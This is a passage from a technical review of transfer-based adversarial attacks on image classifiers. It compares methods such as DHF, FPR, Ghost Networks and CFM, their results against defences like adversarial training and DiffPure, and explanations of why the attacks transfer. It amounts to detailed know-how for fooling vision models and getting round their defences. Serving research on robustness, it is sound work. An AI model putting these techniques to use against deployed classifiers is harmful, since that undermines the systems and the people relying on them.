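Wang, Ge and colleagues later repeated the attack from a ViT surrogate in their benchmark, and their results also average 85.0% over the same seven types of target. The replication is not fully independent, because the benchmark's lead author had written the DHF paper with two members of Liu's group. The next best transformer-specific attack in the benchmark, Adaptive Token Tuning, averages 72.2%. Ming and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attack on Vision Transformer*. It rescales gradients within the surrogate and discards some patches.

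### Randomly reweighting attention

Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2025) introduced FPR in *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement*. They too began with redundancy. Earlier research had shown that a ViT keeps most of its accuracy without a few of its attention layers, and they found that randomly dropping a few during an attack improved transfer, while dropping many could harm it. Liu and colleagues saw a similar pattern with individual attention weights.

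Ren and colleagues considered dropping too aggressive, however, and replaced it with random reweighting:

$$A' = \text{softmax}(A \odot M), \qquad M_{ij} \sim U(1-d,\, 1+d).$$

For ViT-B, the reweighting is applied in five of the twelve blocks. Against six other transformers, MI-FGSM succeeded 51.6% of the time on average. Dropout in the same five blocks raised this to 55.8%, and reweighting raised it to 82.1%. Against six convolutional networks, the corresponding figures were 50.2%, 58.9% and 78.4%. The gap between dropout and reweighting suggests that the gain does not come from freeing the attack of redundant attention, since removing that attention should then have worked about as well as altering it.

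Reweighting is drastic at $d = 25$, their setting for ViT-B, although they describe it as the more moderate option. An average entry of $A$ is about 0.005, and multiplying it by a random factor between −24 and 26 gives a number between −0.12 and 0.13. The second softmax makes all such entries almost equal, and only entries that were already large can still stand out. Reweighting therefore flattens much of the attention map, as Liu and colleagues' mask does if their formula is accurate.

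Ren and colleagues also argue that reweighting shrinks the gradient that flows through the attention maps, which may stop the example from overfitting the surrogate. But in their own results, a method that cuts this gradient off completely in the same blocks averaged 60.6% over 13 models, compared with 80.3% for reweighting, so most of the improvement must come from changing the forward pass.

FPR's other component involves neither randomness nor removal. It keeps a running total of the output $E_t$ of every attention and feed-forward layer across the steps of the attack:

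$$\hat E_t = \eta\,\hat E_{t-1} + s\,E_t.$$

With η = 0.3, about 30% of the total eventually comes from earlier steps, when the image was less adversarial. In that respect, this component resembles mixing in clean features. On its own, it reached 78.4% on the transformers and 79.6% on the convolutional networks, almost as much as reweighting. The two together reached 84.7% and 83.8%.

These results are much better than those Liu and colleagues report for FPR. Both groups used ViT-B as the surrogate to attack VGG-16, PiT-B, Visformer and Swin-T, with the same budget and number of steps, and their averages for MI-FGSM agree to within half a point (48.7% and 49.0%). For FPR, Ren and colleagues report an average of 81.9% on these targets, while Liu and colleagues report 63.6%. The benchmark's figures average 69.0%. FPR needs a different choice of blocks and settings for each surrogate, so the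 settings may explain the gap. Liu and colleagues' method leads FPR by 23 points on the four targets in their own results, but by only about 5 points if Ren and colleagues' FPR figures are used.

### Tuned disturbances in an ensemble

*ViT-EnsembleAttack* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses similar disturbances but explains them by diversity instead of redundancy. It attacks four transformers together and makes three variants of each. One drops random heads, another multiplies the attention scores by random factors, and the third mixes each feed-forward layer's output with a randomly permuted copy of itself.

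They also set the strength of each disturbance more realistically. For each surrogate, an automatic search uses a separate set of images to find the setting whose examples best fool the other three surrogates. Unlike DHF's tuning, this search never uses the target.

The table gives success rates (%), averaged over four underlying attacks. The transformer targets include four robust or adversarially trained models, and the convolutional targets include three adversarially trained networks and a hybrid.

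| Setting | Eight transformers | Eight mainly convolutional models |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ensemble | 70.5 | 48.1 |
| With disturbed variants | 93.4 | 78.8 |
| With steps three times as large | 87.1 | 65.5 |
| With both | 98.0 | 88.1 |

The plain ensemble is a weak baseline because ten ordinary steps were not enough for the attack to converge on its own surrogates. Taking larger steps recovers much of the difference. With larger steps, disturbing the surrogates still adds 10.9 points on transformers and 22.6 on the convolutional group. The attack computes 24 gradients per step, six times as many as the plain ensemble. But a competing ensemble method used about three times as much computation as this attack (excluding the one-off search) and did worse on average, so computation alone does not explain the result.

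Leaving out the feed-forward mixing hurt more than leaving out either attention variant. Cao and colleagues suggest that the two attention variants overlap, so removing one reduces variety less. This fits an ensemble explanation better than one based on the number of spare parameters in each part.

Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Transformers with Feature Diversity Adversarial Perturbation*, exploit the similarity of tokens in a different way. Features tend to become more alike in the middle and late layers of a ViT, and their attack speeds this up by choosing pixel changes that reduce feature diversity. It needs no labels and leaves the surrogate unaltered. They report strong transfer, but in the benchmark the attack averages only 50.6% on the seven undefended targets, far below the attacks that vary the forward pass. Similar tokens may be a sign of redundancy, but on these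 figures, making them more similar exploits it much less effectively than disturbing the network that processes them.

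## Results against defended models and in a common benchmark

Most of the success rates so far are for undefended target models. Defended models are harder to fool. Results on them are also harder to interpret, because many defences make a model less accurate on ordinary images, and an attack success rate normally counts those mistakes as successes.

### How the defences work

Adversarial training trains a network on adversarial examples with their correct labels. Ensemble adversarial training takes these examples from other networks, which prepares the model specifically for transfer attacks. The protection depends on the size of the perturbations in the training data.

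Input processing alters the image before the classifier receives it. JPEG compression discards fine detail. Bit-depth reduction (Bit-Red) gives each pixel value fewer possible levels, which can round away a small perturbation. Feature Distillation (FD) is a form of JPEG compression redesigned as a defence. Random resizing and padding (R&P) displaces the perturbation, using much the same operation as the DIM attack.

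Other defences train a second network to clean the image. The high-level representation guided denoiser (HGD) learns to make the classifier's late features match those of the clean image. The Neural Representation Purifier (NRP) learns to remove perturbations without class labels. DiffPure adds random noise to obscure the perturbation, then removes the noise with a diffusion model, the kind of network used in many image generators.

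Randomised smoothing (RS) classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. It guarantees that very small perturbations cannot change this label, but the guarantee does not cover perturbations as large as ε = 16.

A defender can combine several networks and train them to differ, so that one perturbation is less likely to fool them all. Adaptive Diversity Promoting (ADP) trains the networks to assign different probabilities to the wrong labels. Gradient Alignment Loss (GAL) makes their gradients point in different directions, and DVERGE trains them to rely on different features.

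### Errors that the attack did not cause

Suppose a defended model misclassifies a share $c$ of the clean test images, and the attack's success rate is $s$. If the attack never corrects a mistake by accident, the share of correctly classified images that it turns into errors is

$$b = \frac{s-c}{1-c}.$$

With $c$ = 40% and $s$ = 44%, $b$ is below 7%. The defence withstands the attack on more than nine in ten of the images that the model could originally classify, even though the success rate makes it look as if the defence fails almost half the time.

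Testing only on images that the defended model classifies correctly makes $c$ zero. Targeted attacks also largely avoid the problem, because an ordinary mistake rarely produces the chosen label out of 1,000. $c$ is the same for every attack on a given defence, so it does not much affect the difference between two attacks.

### DHF against eight defences

Wang, Zhang and colleagues, who justify DHF by parameter redundancy, tested it against eight defences. They combined each method with DIM and generated the adversarial examples on their usual three surrogates. The average success rate was 43.1% for the unaltered surrogates, 33.5% for Ghost Networks and 56.2% for DHF. They give an average of 50.9% for SGM, the best of the other methods, but its eight results average 50.0%, so DHF's lead is slightly larger than they report.

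Four of the eight defences (Bit-Red, FD, JPEG and NRP) protect the same ResNet-18, so the eight tests are not independent, and any weakness of that network counts four times in the average. The same methods also attacked ResNet-18 without a defence, which allows a comparison of its defended and undefended success rates. The table gives mean success rates (%), and the third column shows how much of the undefended rate remains with the four defences.

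| Method, with DIM | ResNet-18, undefended | ResNet-18 behind four defences | Share that survives | HGD, R&P and NIPS-r3 | RS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 61.2 | 43.6 | 71 | 49.8 | 20.7 |
| TAP | 68.4 | 51.1 | 75 | 50.8 | 25.5 |
| ILA | 72.5 | 52.8 | 73 | 52.7 | 22.9 |
| SGM | 74.8 | 54.7 | 73 | 52.5 | 23.8 |
| Ghost Networks | 78.1 | 38.4 | 49 | 31.8 | 19.0 |
| DHF | 85.3 | 61.2 | 72 | 56.8 | 34.3 |

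Against the four defences, DHF's adversarial examples keep about 72% of their success rate, almost the same share as examples from the unaltered surrogates. DHF still has a higher success rate against the defences because its examples fool ResNet-18 more often without them, so its advantage here is mostly the transfer gain already seen on undefended models.

The other four defences use their own published models. HGD, R&P and NIPS-r3 were the top three defences in a NeurIPS 2017 competition. DHF's lead over SGM on these ranges from 1.0 point on NIPS-r3 to 6.6 on R&P, and it is 10.5 points on randomised smoothing.

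Wang, Zhang and colleagues say that all the chosen models classify the test images correctly, but it is unclear whether this includes the defended models. If it does, these success rates need no correction for clean error. Even if it doesn't, the smoothed model's clean error on these images is unlikely to be much above 19.0%, because Ghost Networks succeeds only that often against randomised smoothing.

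### The conflict over Ghost Networks

Ghost Networks was the strongest of the methods that Wang, Zhang and colleagues compared with DHF on undefended models, but it did worse than the unmodified surrogate against all eight defences. The researchers call this result surprising and do not explain it.

Li, Bai and colleagues had found the opposite with the same three competition defences. When they added random erosion to the attack that won the competition, its average success rate rose from 33.57% to 39.59%. The table compares this test, published in 2020, with the 2023 test by Wang, Zhang and colleagues. The last three rows give success rates (%) without and with Ghost Networks.

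| | 2020 test | 2023 test |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogates | Eight together, four of them adversarially trained | Three ordinary networks, one at a time |
| Base attack | Momentum attack on the ensemble | DIM |
| Budget ε | 4, 8, 12 or 16, at random | 16 |
| Images | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| HGD | 13.6 → 14.8 | 52.9 → 35.1 |
| R&P | 43.2 → 52.3 | 45.5 → 29.8 |
| NIPS-r3 | 43.9 → 51.7 | 50.9 → 30.6 |

The budget can explain some of the difference in overall level, but not why erosion helps in one test and hurts in the other. Clean errors cannot explain that reversal either, because they are the same with and without ghost networks.

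The surrogates are a more plausible cause. Perturbations that fool adversarially trained surrogates may be better at surviving a defence, and erosion could then add variety without making them less effective. A single ordinary network doesn't provide such perturbations to start from. But ghosts also helped when Li, Bai and colleagues attacked three ensemble adversarially trained networks using only their six ordinary networks as surrogates. With MI-FGSM and ε = 8, mean success rose from 24.3% to 31.2%, and with I-FGSM from 12.7% to 20.3%. The defended networks classify all the original test images correctly, so the attack caused all of these errors.

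Using a single ordinary network as the surrogate is not enough to make ghosts lower an attack's success rate. In the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, the Ghost Networks examples almost certainly came from one ResNet-50, yet they succeeded more often than plain MI-FGSM examples against all five defences. Success rose from 17.9% to 26.3% on HGD, the defence that appears in all three comparisons, and by one to three percentage points on the other four.

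The remaining explanations are the combination with DIM and a fault in the 2023 test. Random resizing and erosion together may disturb the surrogate too much, but the combination worked much better than DIM alone on undefended models, so any harm would have to appear only when a defence is present. The figures for ResNet-18 also look odd. Every other method keeps between 71% and 75% of its success against the four defences, but Ghost Networks keeps only 49%. Erosion might produce unusually fragile perturbations, but a different setting or a mistake in that one row could also produce the low figure.

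So far, two of the three comparisons suggest a modest gain from ghosts, and DHF's lead of nearly 23 points over Ghost Networks on defended models is not reliable evidence that DHF is that much better. Rerunning Ghost Networks with DIM against the same defences would settle the question.

### CFM against a lightly trained network and diverse ensembles

Byun and colleagues tested CFM, which mixes in features from other images, in targeted attacks on defended models. One target was the perturbation-trained ResNet-50 that they also used as a surrogate. With an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate, random resizing (RDI) succeeded in 34.8% of attacks, ODI in 64.7%, and RDI with CFM in 75.5%.

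The defence in this test was very weak. The training perturbations had a Euclidean length of at most 0.1. Changing every value of a 299 by 299 colour image by the maximum of ε = 16 gives a perturbation more than 300 times as long (about 32, with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1). The target also had the same architecture as the surrogate. CFM fooled this ResNet-50 more often than it fooled an ordinary Inception-v3 (65.5%), so the difference in architecture gave more protection than the light training did.

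They also used a single ResNet-50 as the surrogate to attack four ensembles on CIFAR-10, each made of three small ResNet-20 networks. The table gives targeted success rates (%).

| Ensemble | RDI | RDI with Admix | RDI with variance tuning | RDI with CFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.3 | 85.2 | 94.4 | 98.8 |
| ADP | 55.8 | 66.4 | 82.3 | 97.2 |
| GAL | 13.5 | 17.3 | 24.3 | 54.9 |
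| DVERGE | 14.9 | 18.4 | 31.3 | 59.3 |

ADP offers almost no protection against CFM. GAL and DVERGE do better, but CFM still succeeds against them more than half the time, about four times as often as RDI alone. These successes are unlikely to be ordinary classification errors, because a model with a clean error of 10% would predict a randomly chosen wrong class only about 1% of the time.

DVERGE tries to remove the features that an ensemble's members share by training them to use different ones. It lowers CFM's success rate by about 40 points compared with the ordinary ensemble, which suggests that shared features matter to the attack. CFM still succeeds in some cases, either because the training leaves many shared features in place or because it does not stop CFM from attacking several different features at once.

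Byun and colleagues also used a large perturbation budget. In their general settings it was ε = 16, four times the budget in the ILPD experiments on CIFAR-10. These ensembles might be much more robust at ε = 4.

### The 2026 benchmark

The tests so far used different surrogates, budgets and defences. In February 2026, Wang, Ge and colleagues released results for more than a hundred attacks under one protocol. By default, they generated the adversarial examples on ResNet-50, using 1,000 images, ε = 16 and ten steps of MI-FGSM. The protocol's five defences are an adversarially trained network, HGD, randomised smoothing, NRP and DiffPure.

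The table gives untargeted success rates (%), with the undefended VGG-16 for comparison. PGN and OPS, in the last two rows, do not disturb the surrogate's feature maps. OPS computes gradients through many transformations and random perturbations of the image.

| Attack | VGG-16 | Adversarial training | HGD | RS | NRP | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 36.5 | 39.7 | 5.9 | 26.2 | 42.3 | 8.7 |
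| MI-FGSM | 57.9 | 40.6 | 17.9 | 27.4 | 58.5 | 13.3 |
| DIM | 71.0 | 41.4 | 42.0 | 28.8 | 58.3 | 19.9 |
| ILA | 68.7 | 40.0 | 16.2 | 27.1 | 52.5 | 11.3 |
| MUP | 76.5 | 41.3 | 27.8 | 28.4 | 61.6 | 15.3 |
| Ghost Networks | 77.4 | 41.6 | 26.3 | 28.6 | 61.4 | 14.5 |
| DHF | 74.4 | 41.4 | 35.6 | 29.0 | 62.2 | 16.1 |
| ILPD | 87.4 | 43.8 | 56.8 | 32.5 | 66.3 | 28.1 |
| P2FA | 97.9 | 43.9 | 66.3 | 32.2 | 79.5 | 22.2 |
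| BFA | 94.1 | 44.6 | 78.0 | 33.0 | 79.7 | 26.0 |
| PGN | 88.7 | 49.0 | 75.2 | 42.3 | 78.0 | 44.5 |
| OPS | 98.8 | 60.9 | 98.1 | 69.4 | 92.5 | 88.9 |

#### Adversarial training and smoothing

Against the adversarially trained network, P2FA succeeds 43.9% of the time and I-FGSM 39.7%. But I-FGSM fools an undefended Inception-v3 only 17.7% of the time, and an attack that transfers so poorly to ordinary networks is unlikely to break a defended one often. Most of the successes against the adversarially trained network must therefore be images that it misclassifies even without an attack.

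Wang, Ge and colleagues do not report the defended models' clean accuracy, but it can be estimated from the weakest attacks. The lowest success rate of any attack in the benchmark is 38.4% on the adversarially trained network and 26.2% on randomised smoothing. The clean error rates should be no higher than these, and are probably not much lower. With these values for $c$ in the formula above, DHF causes the adversarially trained network to misclassify about 5% of the images it would otherwise classify correctly, and P2FA about 9%. For randomised smoothing, the figures are about 4% for DHF, 8% for P2FA and 9% for ILPD. These are low estimates, because if the clean error is smaller, the attacks caused more of the mistakes.

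On the same basis, OPS breaks more than a third of the adversarially trained network's correct classifications and more than half of those under randomised smoothing. The Distribution Relevant Attack (DRA) succeeds more often, at 70.8% and 85.7% respectively. DRA fine-tunes the surrogate so that its gradients reflect how typical an image is of its class, then attacks the surrogate. Both defences can therefore fail badly at this budget, but randomly perturbing the features of an ordinary ResNet-50 isn't enough to cause that.

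#### Denoisers and diffusion purification

Against HGD, by contrast, I-FGSM succeeds only 5.9% of the time, which shows that the model makes few mistakes on clean images. The 78.0% success rate of a feature attack such as BFA therefore reflects a real failure of the defence. HGD behaves much like an undefended network with an unfamiliar architecture, and ILPD, P2FA and BFA succeed against it more often than against the vision transformer ViT.

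The NRP results depend heavily on the classifier that NRP protects. When Wang, Ge and colleagues attacked ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3 together, success on NRP rose from 58.5% to 93.8%, while success on the adversarially trained network rose by only 2.8 points. Most likely, the classifier behind NRP is one of these four or very similar to one. In that case, the ensemble attack had white-box access to most of the defended system, and NRP still failed to remove the perturbation.

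DiffPure is the hardest of the five defences for most feature-level attacks. Ghost Networks and DHF improve on MI-FGSM by only one to three points against it. ILPD reaches 28.1% and beats P2FA and BFA, though it does worse than them against HGD. I-FGSM reaches only 8.7%, so the model would probably make few of these errors without an attack, and about a fifth of ILPD's attacks probably get through the purification.

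TIM makes a much simpler change, only smoothing the gradient, and does better. It fools VGG-16 as often as MI-FGSM does (57.9%), but raises the success rate on DiffPure from 13.3% to 32.3%. Smoothing spreads the perturbation over broad patches, which are probably harder for a denoiser to separate from the picture. The shape of a perturbation can therefore matter more against purification than how well the example transfers to ordinary networks.

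Of the attacks that disturb features, the redundancy-based attack on vision transformers by Liu, Wang and colleagues is the strongest against DiffPure, at 57.4%. This result is hard to compare with those in the table because the attack used a ViT surrogate, and the trained robust tokens may explain part of its success. The attack reached only 44.5% against the adversarially trained network, compared with 46.4% for FPR from the same surrogate.

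#### Targeted attacks on the same defences

Clean errors hardly affect the targeted results, which draw a sharper line between the defences. CFM, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and 300 steps, reached the chosen label 54.2% of the time on HGD, exactly as often as on the undefended VGG-16. On the other four defences it almost never succeeded:

| Attack | VGG-16 | Adversarial training | HGD | RS | NRP | DiffPure |
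|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODI | 21.3 | 0.0 | 31.6 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| CFM | 54.2 | 0.2 | 54.2 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Learn to Transform | 80.5 | 0.2 | 86.8 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| OPS | 19.7 | 45.2 | 70.0 | 36.3 | 48.8 | 39.1 |

CFM's 0.2% on this adversarially trained network is far below the 75.5% that Byun and colleagues measured on a ResNet-50 with light adversarial training. CFM was also weaker on ordinary networks in the benchmark (54.2% on VGG-16, compared with 84.7% in the original experiments), possibly because the benchmark did not combine it with random resizing, on which it depends. But that cannot account for a fall to nearly zero, which is probably due mostly to the strength of the adversarial training. CFM's success on the lightly trained network is therefore weak evidence of how well it works against strongly defended models.

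OPS is again the exception, though strangely it reaches the target label more than twice as often on the adversarially trained network as on the undefended VGG-16. If this result is correct, these defences do not stop targeted transfer in general. Learn to Transform, which chooses a combination of image transformations at each step, is far better than OPS on ordinary networks but fails against every defence except HGD.

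#### How far the benchmark settles the ranking

Wang, Ge and colleagues warn against direct comparisons between categories of attack, because an attacker can combine methods from different categories. In the untargeted results, DIM does better than DHF against HGD and DiffPure, but DHF was designed to be added to attacks like DIM, as it was in the earlier tests on defences. A fair comparison would add DHF, Ghost Networks and ILPD to the same resizing attack and test them on the same defences.

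The attacks also differ in how much computation they need, which the benchmark's tables do not include. DHF computes one gradient per step, while many recent attacks average the gradients of several altered copies. Wang, Ge and colleagues recommend that researchers report the computation required. They also found that several newer attacks do no better than older methods, which the newer attacks' inventors had often left out of their comparisons. Variance tuning, from 2021, reaches 47.5% on HGD, compared with 35.6% for DHF, though it needs several gradients per step.

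Pretrained weights and image format can also change the results. The standard ResNets are more robust with newer pretrained weights than with the old ones, so two papers that both name "ResNet-50" may have used models that differ in robustness. Some experimenters also test examples with fractional pixel values, but a real attacker has to save the image in a format such as PNG or JPEG, which rounds the values or compresses the image. Wang, Ge and colleagues recommend using the newer weights and saving the images before testing.

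The benchmark leaves gaps in the evidence on feature-level attacks. It includes MUP but neither DWP nor RaPA, the two attacks that prune weights at random. Its adversarially trained network was trained with a fast method published in 2020, and DiffPure dates from 2022. Wang, Ge and colleagues name stronger defences as one of the field's open challenges. Feature-level attacks generated on an ordinary ResNet-50 change few of the adversarially trained network's correct classifications, so they would probably change even fewer on a model with stronger adversarial training, unless the attacker also changes the surrogate.

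## How far parameter redundancy explains the gain in transfer

The redundancy explanation, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues give it for DHF, consists of four claims:

1. The surrogate still classifies correctly when its features change at random.
2. The features that keep the classification correct do not depend on the surrogate's particular weights.
3. Other networks use the same features.
4. An attack on these features therefore fools other networks too.

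Of the four claims, the DHF paper measures only the surrogate's tolerance, in the masking test on ResNet-101, and the result supports that claim for light masking. Tolerance may not be essential, since FTM's adversarial examples transfer best at a setting where its surrogate mislabels nearly half of all clean images. DHF's gain in transfer is consistent with the other three claims but cannot confirm them, because other mechanisms could produce the same gain.

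### Tolerance, shared features and transfer

A simple model shows that tolerance and transfer can be unrelated. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) consider two networks that compute the same output from different features. The first outputs $w \cdot \phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is its feature vector and $w$ is its final weights. The second has features $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and weights $Q^\top w$, so the matrix $Q$ cancels out. The two outputs agree on every image, so any adversarial image that fools one network also fools the other.

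The two networks can still differ in how well they tolerate masking. Suppose that $w$ and $\phi(x)$ are both (1, 1), which gives an output of 2. Setting either feature to zero leaves an output of 1. If $Q$ rotates the features by 45 degrees, both vectors become (√2, 0) in the second network. The output is still 2, but zeroing the first feature reduces it to 0 and zeroing the second has no effect. If a correct classification requires an output above 0.5, the first network is still correct when either feature is masked, while the second is wrong when its first feature is masked. Tolerance to masking therefore depends partly on how a network arranges its features, and that arrangement makes no difference to transfer here.

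Gupta and colleagues focused on perturbations that the attacker adds directly to a network's features. If $Q$ is a random rotation, the perturbation that most harms the first network does no harm to the second on average. With 512 features, its effect on the second network, helpful or harmful, is typically about 3.5% as large as on the first. They also trained ten ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random seed. Perturbations of the images transferred well between these networks, but perturbations of the features hardly transferred at all, except occasionally at the first layer. Optimising the feature perturbations against as many as seven networks did not improve transfer.

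Separately trained networks do not generally have matching activations in the same positions, so the invariant features must be properties that a rotation of the activation space leaves unchanged, such as a response to the same image pattern or the angles between features. DHF and P2FA can still work despite this mismatch, because the target model receives only pixels from them.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested whether those angles affect transfer. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap and changing one feature affects others. The researchers trained small networks to pick the class with the most evidence after passing the input through a narrow layer, such as seven classes through two dimensions. When the inputs were independent,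 networks with different seeds arranged the classes differently, and 5% of adversarial examples transferred. When the inputs occurred in pairs, 33% transferred. With a stronger pattern of correlation, the networks arranged the classes almost identically, and 98% transferred.

This result is good evidence that shared features can cause transfer, but it does not involve spare parameters. The networks differed in their training data, not their size, and they were vulnerable because their narrow layer had too few dimensions. When that layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. The result does not contradict the redundancy argument, because a large network can have surplus weights and too few dimensions at once (ResNet-18 classifies images into 1,000 ImageNet classes from 512 numbers). It does show that networks can share features, and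 adversarial examples can transfer, without surplus weights.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) also links similarity with transfer. It reports that adversarially trained classifiers are sensitive to perturbation in similar parts of the image, and that plain PGD examples transfer among them about as well as OPS examples. Between ordinary networks, this similarity is close to zero and PGD examples transfer weakly. DHF and Ghost Networks mostly attack ordinary networks, so the low similarity counts against the claim that ordinary networks rely on the same features, although a different measure might show more similarity.

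### The lemma from quantisation

Wang, Zhang and colleagues also argue formally that changing late features is harmless. Their argument uses a lemma from *HAWQ-V2* by Dong, Yao and colleagues (2019), a different group from the one behind MI-FGSM. *HAWQ-V2* presents a method for finding which layers can store their weights at low precision. It measures a layer's sensitivity with the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the layer's weights. The average Hessian trace is the trace of $H$ (the sum of its diagonal entries) divided by the number of weights $n$.

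At a minimum of the loss the gradient is zero, so a small weight change $\Delta W$ raises the loss by about $\tfrac12 \Delta W^\top H\, \Delta W$. If the change has equal components along all the eigenvectors of $H$, this becomes

$$\Delta L \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\Delta W\|^2\, \frac{\text{Tr}(H)}{n}.$$

A weight change of a given length therefore raises the loss less in a layer with a lower average trace. In Inception-v3, the first four blocks have the highest average traces, and some later blocks have average traces orders of magnitude lower. Wang, Zhang and colleagues conclude, as a corollary of the lemma, that "appropriately changing the high-level features will not change the model outputs" because an over-parameterised network has redundancy.

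The corollary does not follow from the lemma, which does not establish the redundancy that the corollary assumes. The lemma ranks layers by sensitivity but does not limit how much the loss changes in any of them, so the less sensitive of two layers may still be very sensitive. It also concerns the average loss over many images, which can stay the same while the outputs for individual images change.

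The ranking can fail if the components are unequal. Dong, Yao and colleagues compare the functions $100x^2 + y^2$ and $100x^2 + 99y^2$ to show that the largest eigenvalue alone is a poor measure of sensitivity. The average trace is 101 for the first function and 199 for the second. Yet from the minimum, a step of length 1 along $x$ raises the first function by 100, while a step of the same length along $y$ raises the second by 99. The ranking holds on average over random directions, but DHF's replacement step is not in a random direction, because it changes an activation more the further it lies from the map's mean.

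A more basic problem is that DHF changes activations, not weights. Dong, Yao and colleagues state that their theory also applies to activations if the Hessian is taken with respect to them. But the lemma drops the first-order term on the assumption that the gradient is zero, and training only brings the gradient with respect to the weights to zero, averaged over the training data. The gradient with respect to the activations is small on a clean image that the network classifies with near certainty, but it cannot be zero while the attack is making progress, because the pixel gradient would then also be zero and the attack would have no direction to follow.

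Measuring the sensitivity of activations directly would be more informative. *Channel-wise Hessian Aware trace-Weighted Quantization of Neural Networks* (2020) computes the average Hessian trace for each layer's activations in ResNet-18. Repeating this on partly adversarial images and adding the first-order term would give an estimate of how much DHF's changes affect the loss.

### An ensemble of variants

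The simplest rival explanation, which Li, Bai and colleagues give for Ghost Networks, is that the random variants of the surrogate act as an ensemble. If so, a disturbance that stays the same throughout the attack should not help, and a single fixed ghost is indeed a worse surrogate than the original network. Random disturbance should also help less when the attacker already has several trained networks. RaPA's lead over CFM did shrink in that situation, but the comparison is indirect because CFM also disturbs its surrogates.

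Redundancy could still contribute, because spare weights may let the variants stay accurate while they differ. But the ensemble explanation accounts less well for the benefit of clean features. Most of CFM's gain came from a version that mixes in only the image's own clean features, which adds little variety.

### Flatness: what random changes add to the loss

Another possibility is that the disturbance steers the attack towards flat regions, where small changes to the image or the network barely affect the loss. An attack that redraws the disturbance at each step and accumulates the gradients roughly follows the average loss over all draws, so a Taylor expansion of that average shows what the attack optimises.

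Let $L(z)$ be the loss as a function of one layer's feature map $z$. From here on, $\nabla L$ and $H$ are its gradient and Hessian with respect to the activations. If the attacker adds random noise $\xi$ with mean zero and covariance Σ, then

$$\mathbb{E}[L(z+\xi)] \approx L(z) + \mathbb{E}[\nabla L\cdot \xi] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[\xi^\top H \xi] = L(z) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{tr}(H\Sigma).$$

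The first-order term averages to zero. The remaining term measures how sharply the loss curves in the directions of the noise. A targeted attack minimises its loss, so this term pushes the attack towards examples with low curvature.

Both kinds of erosion in Ghost Networks have a mean of zero. Dropout with strength Λ adds

$$\frac{\Lambda}{2(1-\Lambda)} \sum_i H_{ii}\, z_i^2,$$

and random scaling of a skip connection adds $\tfrac{\Lambda^2}{6}\, z^\top H z$, where $z$ is the map that the connection carries and $H$ belongs to the block's output. At Λ = 0.22, the value for ResNet-50, the factor in front is only 0.008. Scaling also tests the curvature at each block in a single direction, that of the map itself. It is therefore a limited way of finding regions that are flat in every direction.

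#### Mixing is mostly a fixed reduction

DHF's mixing does not have a mean of zero. It subtracts $\eta d$ from the adversarial feature map, where $d = z^{adv} - z$ is the feature change that the attack has produced so far. The expansion becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[L(z^{adv} - \eta d)] \approx L(z^{adv}) - \mathbb{E}[\eta]\,\nabla L\cdot d + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[\eta^2]\; d^\top H d.$$

With η uniform between 0 and 0.2, $\mathbb{E}[\eta] = 0.1$ and $\mathbb{E}[\eta^2] = 0.2^2/3 \approx 0.013$. The coefficient is therefore 0.1 for the first-order term and about 0.0067 for the curvature term. The first-order term estimates how much the loss would fall if the attack's feature change shrank by a tenth. An untargeted attack maximises the average loss, so DHF favours feature changes that still work when they are smaller, much as ILPD does.

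Randomness contributes very little to this result. Fixing η at 0.1 would leave the first-order term unchanged and lower the curvature coefficient from 0.0067 to 0.005. If the expansion is accurate, DHF's mixing should work almost as well with a constant η, but if its benefit comes from variety, fixing η should remove much of the gain. Testing this would take little compute. However, the calculation covers only one layer, whereas DHF mixes features at many.

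#### Curvature in untargeted attacks

The flatness explanation is harder to apply to untargeted attacks. These try to *raise* the loss, so a positive $\tfrac12\text{tr}(H\Sigma)$ favours points where the loss curves upward. At a sharp peak in the loss, $H$ is negative, and the term does steer the attack away. But cross-entropy is convex in the output scores, and the later layers of a typical convolutional network are linear as long as none of their units switches on or off. $H$ then cannot be negative in any direction, so zero-mean noise can steer an untargeted attack away from sharp peaks only where units do switch.

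CFM raises a similar problem because it follows the target label's raw score, which is linear in the features under the same condition and so has zero curvature. CFM's gain in transfer must therefore come mainly from disturbances that switch units on or off, which a local expansion describes poorly.

#### Evidence for flatness, and its limits

There is good evidence that flatness helps in other attacks. Qin and colleagues look for adversarial images whose neighbours also fool the surrogate. They argue that a slight change in the surrogate's parameters can ruin an example at a sharp minimum of the attack's loss but not one at a flat minimum. Plots of the loss around their finished examples show that these lie in flatter regions than examples from the baseline attacks.

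Adversarial examples also transfer better from flatter surrogates. *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020) finds that stopping a surrogate's training early improves transfer, and suggests low curvature as the reason. In *Going Further* (2023), seven training methods that reduce a surrogate's sharpness significantly improve transfer. These methods change how the network is trained and leave its number of parameters the same.

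Flatness can mislead, though. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) describes regions that look flat close to the example but have sharp changes in loss around them. Some attacks check how much the loss varies nearby, and others check how large the gradient gets. Zhang, Wang and colleagues combined the two measures in that paper and obtained better transfer than six earlier attacks. Even a truly flat region on the surrogate does not guarantee transfer without some similarity between surrogate and target. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) also reports a trade-off between a surrogate's smoothness and how closely its gradients match the target's.

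### Interactions between pixel changes

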